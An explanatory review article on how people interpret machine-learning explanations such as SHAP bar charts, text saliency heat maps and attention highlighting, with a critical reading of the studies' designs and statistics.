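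The third experiment is the most worrying because it suggests that a company could make a biased model look fairer without hiding or falsifying anything. Everyone saw explanations of the same biased model, and comprehension was almost the same in both groups. But people perceived less bias and trusted the model more when pointing at a feature brought up its profile than when they saw a simpler display without axes. The experiment can't establish that trust rose *because* people perceived less bias, since a more elaborate display might also inspire trust by looking more thorough.

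The small effects are less certain than the reported p-values indicate. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would normally have a p-value of around 0.2, but the researchers report p < 0.001 for effects of that size. The most likely explanation is that they counted each person's seven scenarios as separate observations. Answers from the same person are related, so this would overstate the evidence.

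The case that explicit values help people read an explanation is fairly strong. The case that a display's design affects perceived bias and trust is weaker but still plausible. The claim that perceived bias connects comprehension to trust is the weakest of the three.

Perceiving more bias doesn't always mean detecting it better. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it used age and sex as inputs, and all 19 non-binary participants considered both models discriminatory. A label such as "sex" can arouse suspicion even when the bar beside it is short. Gender bias in AI is well known, so these results may not carry over to less familiar kinds of bias.

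### Do data scientists read the charts better?

Most of the people in the loan study knew little about machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested professionals, who in theory should know what the charts mean. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each feature's contribution comes directly from the model.

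The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model of people's incomes. They tested the participants on six issues, either by planting a fault in the data or by asking about a common problem. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made the predictions spike at age 38.

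On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong with age. One of the other seven wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked them to describe the axes of the charts. Their descriptions of the score axis in explanations of single predictions fell into four groups:

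| Description of the score axis | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% |

Many of those who misunderstood the axis thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. This is a more basic mistake than misjudging a bar's length. Someone can correctly pick out the third most important feature without knowing what the numbers measure.

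Some participants saw charts with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they considered the model just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants leaned towards using the model.

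People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read values from the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience also rated the model as less ready for use. These results come from exploratory analyses, and experience correlated only weakly with scepticism (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model). There were also exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw the scrambled charts and reported no "red flags".

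A more recent study gives even less reason to expect experts to do better. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, along with SHAP plots. Afterwards, the novices correctly answered 80.9% of ten questions about the data and the model, and the experts 74.2%. The groups were small and the difference was less than one question, so the result doesn't show that novices are better. The novices also had training or experience in data science, so the study doesn't compare experts with the general public.

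How the two groups worked is more informative than their scores. According to Naqvi and colleagues, novices examined the plots thoroughly and let them guide their exploration, which helped them remember details but made over-reliance more likely. Experts started with their own hypotheses and used the plots selectively. The novices' approach is better suited to a quiz about what the plots show. An expert who skims a plot and then checks the underlying data could score worse on the quiz and still be better at finding a fault in the model.

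The name "feature importance" is part of the problem because it covers scores with different meanings. A 2022 study by Collaris and Weerts found that many data scientists misunderstand these scores, and the two told Cursor that even some researchers who study explanation methods mix them up.

Weerts thinks that data scientists often adopt a software package because many others use it and its output looks plausible. Several of the professionals Kaur and colleagues observed reasoned this way, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

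### Reading more into a chart than it contains

The mistakes so far could partly reflect unfaithful scores, since methods such as SHAP and LIME can misrepresent a complicated model. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ruled this out by using models simple enough to explain exactly. They asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to interpret four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts the risk of disease:

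- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a sentence describing a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation had enough information to settle one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart showed that BMI and insulin mattered to the model, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a statement said that higher values raised the risk, the correct answer was "cannot infer".

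With the bar chart, 68% of people were right about the statement the chart could settle. The paper's regression results imply that only about 20% were right about the statement it could not settle, which is worse than random guessing among three options. People who got that second statement wrong were significantly more confident than those who got it right. Results for the map were similar, with 85% correct about information it contained and roughly 24% correct about information it did not.

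Unlike the bars in a SHAP plot of a single prediction, these bars describe the whole model and have no sign. Inferring a direction from them is therefore a different error from misreading a SHAP bar.

As in the house-price study, some participants may have relied on common sense instead of the chart, since most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. People rated the bar chart and the map as the easiest to understand, and they rarely recognised the limits of either. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from only four kinds of explanation, each with its own questions. The model itself was hard to understand, yet people were not much better at recognising what it did not show (roughly 27% correct). They did best with the single sentence about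 a changed input, but only 39% were right.

Education helped people understand the explanations and recognise their limits. Self-reported knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect, though only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge. The researchers suggest combining explanations so that each shows what the others leave out, but did not test any combinations. They doubt that warnings would be enough, because nobody can list everything a chart does not show.

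### Bars of the same length with different scores

One way in which a bar chart misleads has nothing to do with the reader's assumptions about the model. In *per-example scaling*, the software stretches the axis of each explanation until the largest score fills the available space:

bar length = maximum length × |score| ÷ largest |score| in this explanation

Suppose that a loan model's average predicted probability of approval is 0.30. Anna's prediction is 0.60 and Ben's is 0.315. With a maximum bar length of 10 cm, their explanations look like this:

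| Feature | Anna's score | Ben's score | Bar length in both charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | +0.40 | +0.02 | 10 cm to the right |
| Working hours | −0.20 | −0.01 | 5 cm to the left |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.005 | 2.5 cm to the right |

The bars for Anna and Ben are identical, although Anna's scores are 20 times as large. Only the numbers on the chart show that education had a large effect on Anna's prediction and almost none on Ben's. Ben's prediction is close to the average, but the bars don't show why. Coloured highlighting also hides differences in size between texts if the software uses the strongest shade for the largest score in each text.

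Per-example scaling works well for a single explanation. Anna and Ben can each see at once that education mattered twice as much as working hours, but the scaling causes problems when someone compares the two charts.

Participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* had to make this kind of comparison. They studied explanations of three homes and then answered questions about another. The model sorted homes into three price classes, and SHAP's display showed the contributions to each class. The software scaled the bars inconsistently, drawing long ones even when every feature had contributed very little. Although all the participants had a technical background, eight of the 22 who used SHAP complained that the scaling had "fooled" them and that they had needed extra time to work out the real contributions.

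These complaints came from interviews, and the researchers did not test a version with a fixed scale, so nobody knows how many wrong answers a fixed scale would have prevented. But Kaur and colleagues saw the same problem. One data scientist in their study called incompatible scales a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many others did not notice that the axis ranges differed and so misjudged the contributions.

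Comparing cases can help people learn to predict what a model will do. In the same study of house prices, seven of the 22 SHAP users initially gave the right answers about a home the model had misclassified. After seeing explanations of other mistakes and near misses, 12 did. Some of this improvement could come from practice, since the questions and test cases were the same both times.

The researchers recommend fixed scales. In the loan example, a scale that fits Anna's scores would shrink Ben's bars to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 mm. A reader could then see that no feature had much effect on Ben's prediction, but would struggle to see which one had the most.

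The software would also need the largest possible score in advance. SHAP scores for a probability always lie between −1 and +1, so a scale with those limits would fit everyone's scores. But Anna's longest bar would then take up only 40% of the space on its side, and Ben's 2%. Scores in log-odds or dollars have no such limits. A designer would have to choose a maximum and cut off any bar that exceeded it, or let one extreme case shrink the bars in every other chart.

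Another option is to use a common scale only for the explanations the reader is comparing. This wastes less space, but the software has to redraw all the charts whenever the reader adds a case with a larger score.

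## How readers misjudge coloured words

To read a text heat map, people need only one rule, that a stronger colour means a more influential word. A bar chart requires them to understand an axis, units and sometimes a baseline. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow the heat map's rule. They mostly did, but their judgement of a word also depended on its length, the colours around it and their own opinion of it.

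### Rating one word at a time

Participants saw a short sentence from an online review, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don.", with a red background behind each word. A stronger red meant a higher attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers presented the colours as an explanation of a model that judges sentiment. They then picked one word at random and asked how important it was to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important").

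For the first study, the researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated one word in each of 150 sentences, for a total of 7,500 ratings. The sentences had at most 11 tokens. All the letters had the same width, so the coloured area was exactly proportional to the number of characters. The researchers left out a practice round because they wanted to see whether people's judgements changed with experience.

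The scores were random numbers rather than a real model's output, and each participant saw different ones. Schuff and colleagues wanted to cover the whole range of colours evenly, and they point out that a real model's reasoning may not make sense to a human anyway. Random scores also make a word like "horrible" pale as often as dark. A real sentiment model would probably give it a high score, so if people rated it as important, nobody could tell whether they were following the colour or their own opinion.

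The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings, a GAM with a separate curve for each possible influence:

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots$$

The statistical model also includes combinations of influences, and it adjusts for individual sentences and for people who give high or low ratings to everything. It treats perceived importance as a continuous scale and divides that scale into the seven ratings. In the first study, for example, values between 3.29 and 5.15 correspond to a rating of 4.

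This method tests whether readers rate two words of the same colour differently because, say, one is longer than the other, so it doesn't need a "correct" rating for each colour.

In a second study, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of words in German sentences, again with random scores, but for a supposed fact-checking model. A third study used real scores for English reviews, computed with integrated gradients. This method changes the input step by step from a neutral baseline to the actual text and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. A new group of 60 people gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them for ordinary heat maps and the rest for two alternative displays.

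### What affected the ratings besides colour

Word length distorted ratings most consistently. In the English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In the German study, they levelled off around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. That doesn't account for the lower ratings of the longest English words, which the researchers only partly explain.

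**Sentence length** had the opposite effect: people gave a word of the same colour a lower rating in a longer sentence. Long sentences contain more shades of red, and the researchers suggest that people withheld their highest ratings because they could not tell what the maximum looked like.

People also considered how a word's shade ranked within the sentence. They rated the same shade lower when more of the other words were darker. One participant gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be "the third darkest" of four levels of highlighting.

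This is only partly a mistake, since a moderately coloured word is the most important one in a sentence where everything else is pale. But it causes problems when readers compare two texts. The colour scale here was fixed, yet readers partly rescaled the colours. A fixed scale may therefore help less with heat maps than the complaints about bar charts suggest.

The fourth influence was the reader's own sense of **sentiment**. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. The researchers think that people replaced the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what would matter to themselves. Some comments support this. One person gave a full stop only a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they could not see why a full stop would matter.

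As with the house prices, common sense can keep readers from finding faults. A reader who dismisses strongly coloured words because they seem meaningless could fail to notice that a classifier relies on "Posting" and "Host".

Finally, ratings rose with **exposure** over the session, perhaps because people at first left room for more extreme colours. In the English study, the increase continued through all 150 sentences. In the German one, it levelled off about halfway, possibly because the longer German sentences showed people more coloured words at a time. Someone who looks at only two or three heat maps probably still judges them with this initial caution.

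Some people also treated very pale colours as no colour at all and gave those words the lowest rating, although a pale word has a small score rather than none.

### How large the distortions are

Plots in Schuff's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, show that in the English study, going from no colour to full red raised perceived importance by more than 10 units. None of the other influences above changed it by more than about 1 unit. One point on the rating scale covers roughly 2 units, so each of these other influences changed a rating by at most about half a point.

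Each distortion was comparable to changing the colour by up to a tenth of its full range. That's too little to make a pale word look dark, but it can matter for words with similar scores. In "I really loved this amazing film", "loved" scored 0.147 and "amazing" 0.156. If full red stands for 0.156, the two differ by only 6% of the colour range, so a reader shouldn't conclude anything from which one looks more important.

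Some effects in the German study were larger. A number such as "one" scored 1.39 units higher than a punctuation mark of the same colour, or between two thirds of a rating point and a full point. Words in all capitals scored 1.91 units higher than lower-case words, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96.

### Which distortions recurred

A follow-up by much the same team, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. The researchers analysed 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real language model. Together with the first three studies, this gives five sets of ratings for ordinary heat maps:

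| Influence | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exposure | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank in sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
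| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |

"Yes" means a statistically significant effect. "No" doesn't rule out an effect, especially in the two sets with real scores, which contain fewer ratings than most of the others. The effect of sentiment in the integrated-gradients study narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Word length is the only distortion that appeared every time, and it has the clearest physical cause. Exposure is nearly as well supported. The evidence for rank is mixed, but rank had an effect in both sets with real scores, which are the ones that matter in practice. Sentence length seems to be the weakest of the five main distortions, since it appeared in the first two studies and never again with an ordinary heat map.

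Grammatical role affected ratings in all three sets where people thought the model was checking facts, but in neither of the sets about sentiment. The German researchers attributed this to times and numbers mattering more for judging whether a statement is true than for judging whether a review is positive. If so, this is the same bias as the one for sentiment, in which people give extra weight to whatever they would look for themselves.

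The entry for capital letters in the last column differs from the text of the follow-up. The text reports a significant effect for both kinds of score, but the follow-up's detailed results for SHAP give p = 0.71, which is not significant.

### Two attempts to remove the distortions

The third study by Schuff and colleagues compared the ordinary heat map with two alternatives, bars and corrected colours. Every participant used each of the three displays for 50 sentences.

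Each word had its own bar, drawn separately from the text. The researchers expected two advantages. Every bar had the same space, so long words no longer got bigger marks. The top and bottom of that space stood for 1 and 0, which gave readers a fixed reference that colours lack.

The colour correction was more ambitious. It used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word would seem to readers, and then adjusted the colour to cancel the predicted distortion. The procedure has four steps:

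1. Predict how important the word will seem in the colour currently shown, given its length, its sentence and so on.
2. Predict how important a word with the same original score would seem in a neutral reference context.
3. If the first prediction is higher, make the word slightly paler. If it is lower, make it slightly darker.
4. Do the same for the other words and repeat with smaller and smaller changes.

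The repetition is needed because changing one word's colour can change the rank of all the others. In one example, "many thanks 2scompany ...", the procedure predicted that "thanks" would seem too important to readers, so it made that word paler and the rest of the text darker.

The table gives the p-values for each influence on the ratings, with low values indicating a distortion:

| Influence | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
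| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word length | < 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | < 0.0001 |
| Rank in sentence | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exposure | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

With bars, the estimated curve for word length was almost completely flat, as the researchers had hoped. This supports the idea that the coloured area had caused the problem. But bars did not remove the effect of rank, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the fixed reference points to help. People seem to compare each mark with its neighbours even when they can see the ends of the scale.

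Bars also lowered ratings overall by roughly 0.4 of a point. Schuff suspects that people underestimate scores drawn as bars, and recommends filling the empty space above each bar with a second colour. That design comes from research on other kinds of bar chart, and the dissertation doesn't test it on attribution scores.

The corrected colours performed worse than the paper's conclusion implies. Schuff and colleagues count exposure as a success because ratings no longer changed over the session, but exposure had no significant effect with the ordinary colours in this study either, so there may have been little to correct. Word length still affected ratings, though in a different pattern. Sentence length had a strong effect that it did not have with the ordinary colours, and the effect of sentiment became clearer.

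One possible reason is the choice of reference context. The researchers generated about 10,000 random combinations of word and sentence properties and chose the one with the median predicted importance, which was an imaginary word of 24.6 characters in a sentence of 4.1 words. They had removed all ratings of words with 20 or more characters before fitting the statistical model, so it had no data on words that long. This may also help explain why corrected colours raised ratings by about 0.7 points overall.

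Even a better version of the correction would give different colours to two words with equal scores, so a legend linking colours to scores would be wrong. The correction also depends on data from one group of readers. Schuff and colleagues suggest that biases such as the one for sentiment vary so much between people that the software would have to adapt to each reader.

### How "New" can affect the rating of "York"

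The first three studies considered the words around the rated word mainly for their colours. But readers take in some words together. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", most people read "New York" as a unit, although the heat map colours each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues investigated whether the colour of one word in such a unit affects how important the other seems.

A neighbouring word could affect how important readers rate a coloured word in two ways. *Assimilation* moves the rating towards the neighbour's score. If "New" is dark red and "York" is medium red, "York" seems more important than its colour indicates. *Contrast* moves the rating away from the neighbour's score. If the neighbour is "since", also in dark red, "York" seems less important than its colour indicates.

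The researchers counted two words as a phrase only if they both belonged together in the grammatical structure of the sentence and occurred together unusually often in a collection of seven million Wikipedia sentences. The second criterion alone would have let in pairs such as "is a". The statistical model then estimated the influence of left and right neighbours, inside and outside phrases, after allowing for known distortions.

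| Neighbour | Example | Random scores | SHAP scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, same phrase | effect of "New" on "York" | assimilation (p = 0.04) | no clear effect (p = 0.49) |
| Right, same phrase | effect of "York" on "New" | no clear effect (p = 0.58) | assimilation or contrast (p = 0.01) |
| Left, different phrase | effect of "in" on "New" | contrast (p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.37) |
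| Right, different phrase | effect of "since" on "York" | contrast (p = 0.05) | no clear effect (p = 0.06) |

When the scores were random, readers' ratings of a word shifted towards the colour of a neighbour in the same phrase and away from the colour of other neighbours. The shift towards a neighbour occurred only when that neighbour was on the left and the rated word had a medium colour. The researchers connect this with a theory in psychology that people who look at a whole tend towards assimilation, while people who look at details tend towards contrast.

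The SHAP results don't fit that pattern. The only significant influence came from the right-hand word in a phrase, which had no effect with random scores. This neighbour produced assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when the rated word had a medium colour. Both experiments indicate that a neighbour's influence depends on which side it is on and whether it belongs to the same phrase, but the effects of these two factors differ between the experiments.

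Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on each other, while the random scores did not. If "New" and "York" usually get similar scores, people rarely see one dark and the other pale, so the statistical model has little data to estimate the effect. The SHAP experiment also had only about half as many participants.

Chance is another possible explanation. Each experiment tested four kinds of neighbour, and two of the significant results for random scores were close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers found similar patterns when they varied their definition of a phrase, but they used the same ratings each time, so this doesn't rule out a fluke in the data. The example of "New" affecting "York" therefore has rather weak support, with p = 0.04 in one experiment and no significant effect in the other. The contrast effect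 from an unrelated word on the left has better support, though again only with random scores.

### Whether single words are the wrong unit

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that their results "question whether" developers should keep presenting text explanations word by word. Schuff puts both sets of experiments under a stronger heading, "Heatmaps Considered Harmful". The evidence shows that readers don't judge a word's importance by its colour alone, but it isn't strong enough to show that word-level heat maps do more harm than good.

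Neither paper compared word-level colours with colours for whole phrases. Giving "New York" a single score would remove any influence between its two words, but neighbouring coloured phrases could still affect each other in the same way. Software that adds up the scores in each sentence avoids the problem within a sentence but no longer shows scores for individual words or phrases.

The participants were also lay people who knew nothing about the model whose explanations they judged. Professionals who see heat maps every day might learn to ignore word length. But data scientists often misread charts of attribution scores, so they may not read colours any better.

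The short texts are a bigger limitation. People could easily look at every word in an 11-token review, but they scan the heat map of a long document for dark patches. These experiments can't show whether long words would then attract even more attention, or whether word length would hardly matter because people respond to clusters of colour.

The most basic limitation is that the ratings are people's own reports of how important a word seemed, so some of the changes over the session may reflect how people use a seven-point scale rather than how they see colours. A distorted rating also need not lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. In a later experiment with 200 people, Schuff found that heat maps made a model feel more predictable than bars did, but that the choice of display did not significantly affect how well people predicted its output.

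Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a "proof of existence" and advise developers either to test their own setting or to plan for the possibility that the same effects occur there. This advice is sensible, and it is easy to justify for word length, because that effect appeared in all five sets of ratings.

Readers also have complaints about coloured words that judging the shades more accurately would not fix. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which used medical documents, usefulness ratings for the highlighted words peaked at about 3 out of 5 and depended partly on the form of highlighting. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, disliked word highlighting because it did not connect the words to the system's reasoning. A few valued it as a quick guide when they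 didn't need depth, and several suggested combining it with a written explanation.

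## Colour against bars on the same text

Showing attribution scores as bars stopped word length from distorting people's ratings, but reading a word's score more accurately is only useful if it helps people understand the model. Two other experiments compared colour and bars on the same texts. In one, medical experts found coloured backgrounds more helpful than bars. In the other, Schuff's experiment with 200 people, the choice of display affected how predictable people found a model but had no significant effect on how well they predicted it.

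### Four versions of a medical abstract

Epistemonikos is a non-profit database of medical research that sorts articles by type of study, such as randomised trials or systematic reviews (which gather and assess the existing studies on a question). For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Andrés Carvallo and colleagues trained a language model to do the sorting. Five medical experts then labelled 200 abstracts each with the model's help. They saw the model's label, its probability for that label, and the abstract in one of four versions:

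- plain text
- a darker background behind more important words
- darker letters for more important words and paler letters for the rest
- a horizontal bar under each word, longer for more important words

After each abstract, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5. These are the averages that Carvallo and colleagues report, with a dash where they give none:

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
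| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

Bars did worst every time, but all of these averages are below the middle of the scale. By contrast, the experts rated the model's probability above 4 on average for every type of article, whichever version of the abstract they saw. The model was very accurate (0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure), so an expert who accepted its label would rarely have been wrong and had little reason to study the highlighted words.

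The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, on which lower scores are better for these four items:

| Display | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

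Background colour seems to score best overall, although plain text was slightly less frustrating. Text brightness may have scored poorly because pale letters are hard to read. But the standard deviations are mostly between 20 and 30 points, and the researchers report no significance tests for these scores. If each expert filled in the questionnaire once per display, each average would have a standard error of around 11 points, so most of the differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

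The small number of experts also weakens the helpfulness ratings as evidence. Suppose all five used each display equally often, and one always gave colour a 5 and bars a 1. Even if the other four rated the two displays equally, the averages would differ by 0.8, close to the 0.83 gap for systematic reviews. The results for the other article types add less support than they seem to, because they come from the same five people.

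The displayed scores may also have been poor. They were *attention weights*, numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each token when it processes another. Carvallo and colleagues took the weights from the model's last layer and averaged them into one score per word. They cite both Jain and Wallace (2019), who argue that attention weights don't explain predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who defend them as explanations under certain conditions. If the weights had little to do with the model's decisions, no display could have made them very helpful. That would explain the low ratings overall but not the gap between colour and bars, since every display showed the same weights.

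The study's results are compatible with the usual ranking of visual channels, which puts bar length above colour, although Carvallo and colleagues conclude that they contradict it. The ranking is about how accurately people read values, and nobody in this study had to read one. The experts' labels could have shown whether any display made them faster or more accurate, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't report what the experts chose in a second phase, when they could pick their own display or turn it off. The study is therefore evidence of how helpful the displays seemed to people doing realistic work.

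### A model that people could work out by hand

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, avoided doubtful scores by using a very simple sentiment classifier. The classifier looks up each word's score in a dictionary and adds the scores together:

$$\text{total} = \sum_{\text{words}} \text{score}(\text{word})$$

The classifier outputs "positive" if the word scores add up to more than zero, and "negative" otherwise. Its decision depends only on these scores, so an explanation that shows them is faithful by construction.

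The classifier also makes mistakes that a person could learn to expect. It can't handle negation properly, and it treats "don't" differently from "do not". These are four of the examples that participants saw:

| Sentence | Words highlighted | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I do not like it! | not, like | negative |
| I don't like it! | like | positive |
| Would not recommend. | not, recommend | negative |
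| Wasn't good... | good | positive |

The researchers divided 150 people into six groups of 25. Two groups saw no explanations, two saw heat maps and two saw bars. In each pair, one group could also type in their own sentences and see the classifier's decision, with an explanation if their group had one. Another 50 people saw versions of the classifier with random noise in the word scores and got no explanations.

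All participants studied 20 short restaurant reviews with the classifier's decisions, half of which were wrong. They then predicted its decisions for new sentences. Researchers call this ability *simulatability*, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs given its explanations. Finally, participants rated how predictable the system felt, using a seven-point scale for six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

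### How predictable the classifier felt

Among people who only read the examples, heat maps made the classifier feel more predictable than bars did (p = 0.010). The difference was about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, or a third of a standard deviation. The regression estimates, relative to people who read the examples without explanations, are:

| Display | Only read the examples | Also tried their own sentences |
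| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0 | +0.16 |
| Heat map | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| Bars | −0.08 | +0.17 |

Heat maps lost their advantage among people who tried their own sentences, and the estimate for bars was slightly higher. This comparison is less reliable because about a fifth of the people given the interactive tool never used it, and the researchers counted them with those who only read. But the result doesn't support a general rule that heat maps make models feel more predictable.

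The researchers' method of calculating the difference also has a problem. Their regression compares people who gave the same ratings for trust and, on another questionnaire, for how transparent, understandable and predictable the system seemed. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the displays, so the displays could have influenced the ratings too.

If people with heat maps trusted the classifier less than people with bars did, but found it equally predictable on average, the regression would still show an advantage in predictability for heat maps. Trust and felt predictability usually rise together, so among people with equal trust, those with heat maps would give the higher predictability ratings. Schuff, Adel and Vu did find lower trust with heat maps than with bars (p = 0.005), in a regression that held felt predictability constant. The two findings may therefore reflect the same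 pattern in the data. The plain averages for each display would help to settle this, but the researchers don't report them.

Lower trust was not a bad outcome here, since the classifier got half of the examples wrong. The heat maps may have made its faults more obvious. A reader who sees "like" highlighted but not "don't" can tell that the classifier missed the negation.

### How well people predicted its decisions

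The classifier's decision matched the obvious meaning of ten of the 20 new sentences, such as "Tasty food!", but not of the other ten, such as "Wouldn't recommend." Someone who went only by the meaning of each sentence would have got half of them right.

Whether people saw no explanation, heat maps or bars had no significant effect on the number of correct predictions (p = 0.24). Among people who only read the examples, estimated accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with heat maps than with no explanation (one more correct answer out of 20), and 4 points higher with bars.

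This result is good evidence against a large difference between the two displays. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of bars to 8 points in favour of heat maps. A 20-point advantage for either display would be very hard to reconcile with the data.

But the result doesn't show that the displays work equally well, or that explanations are useless. It's still plausible that heat maps improve on no explanation by 10 points, which many designers would welcome. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect psychologists should care about. With 25 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups would detect an effect of that size less than 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would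 take about 100 people per group.

The display had a significant effect on people's feelings but not on their accuracy. The researchers did not test whether these effects differed from each other, so the two p-values also don't show that the display affects feelings more than accuracy.

If explanations really did make little difference here, the design of the experiment may be part of the reason. The sentences were so short that people could often guess which words mattered. Both displays also showed only the size of each score, not its sign. In "I do not like it!", a reader could see that "not" and "like" both mattered, but not that their scores had opposite signs, which anyone trying to add up the scores needs to know. Separate colours for positive and negative scores, or bars on either side of a zero line, might have helped more.

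### Confidence that did not track accuracy

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge how predictable a classifier is comes from the 50 who saw noisy versions of it. They made significantly fewer correct predictions (p < 0.001), as expected, since random noise can't be predicted. But they didn't find the classifier any less predictable, even though the examples included two repeated sentences so that people could notice if it gave different answers to the same input.

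Schuff, Adel and Vu suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Everyone has an opinion about whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken their opinion for knowledge of the classifier. The researchers' earlier test of the questionnaire supports this idea. They showed another 200 people a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, a task in which common sense was no help. Those participants did rate the system as less predictable when it behaved inconsistently.

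Across the 200 people in the sentiment experiment, the correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. The researchers emphasise that felt predictability did help to predict accuracy in a regression that controlled for trust and several other factors (p = 0.01). The simple correlation is more relevant to a designer who has only users' ratings, because it means the designer can learn almost nothing from them about whether users can predict the model.

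### Whether bars make scores look smaller

Schuff, Adel and Vu suggest that *within-the-bar bias* may explain why the classifier felt less predictable with bars. The term comes from Newman and Scholl's *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted* (2012). When a bar shows the average of some data, people tend to think that a value just below the top of the bar is more likely to belong to the data than one the same distance above it, though the two should be equally likely. By analogy, readers of an attribution chart might perceive each score as lower than the top of its bar. They would then underestimate how much the words matter and end up with a vaguer idea of the model.

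This analogy is rather loose because an attribution bar shows a single number, with no data points above and below it to misjudge. Even for averages, researchers disagree about how common the error is. *Bar Tip Limit Error and Characteristics of Drawn Data Distributions* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which participants drew the data points. Only 21% to 27% put nearly all of them inside the bar, apparently because they took the bar for a count. But Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, excluded everyone who made that mistake and still found the bias.

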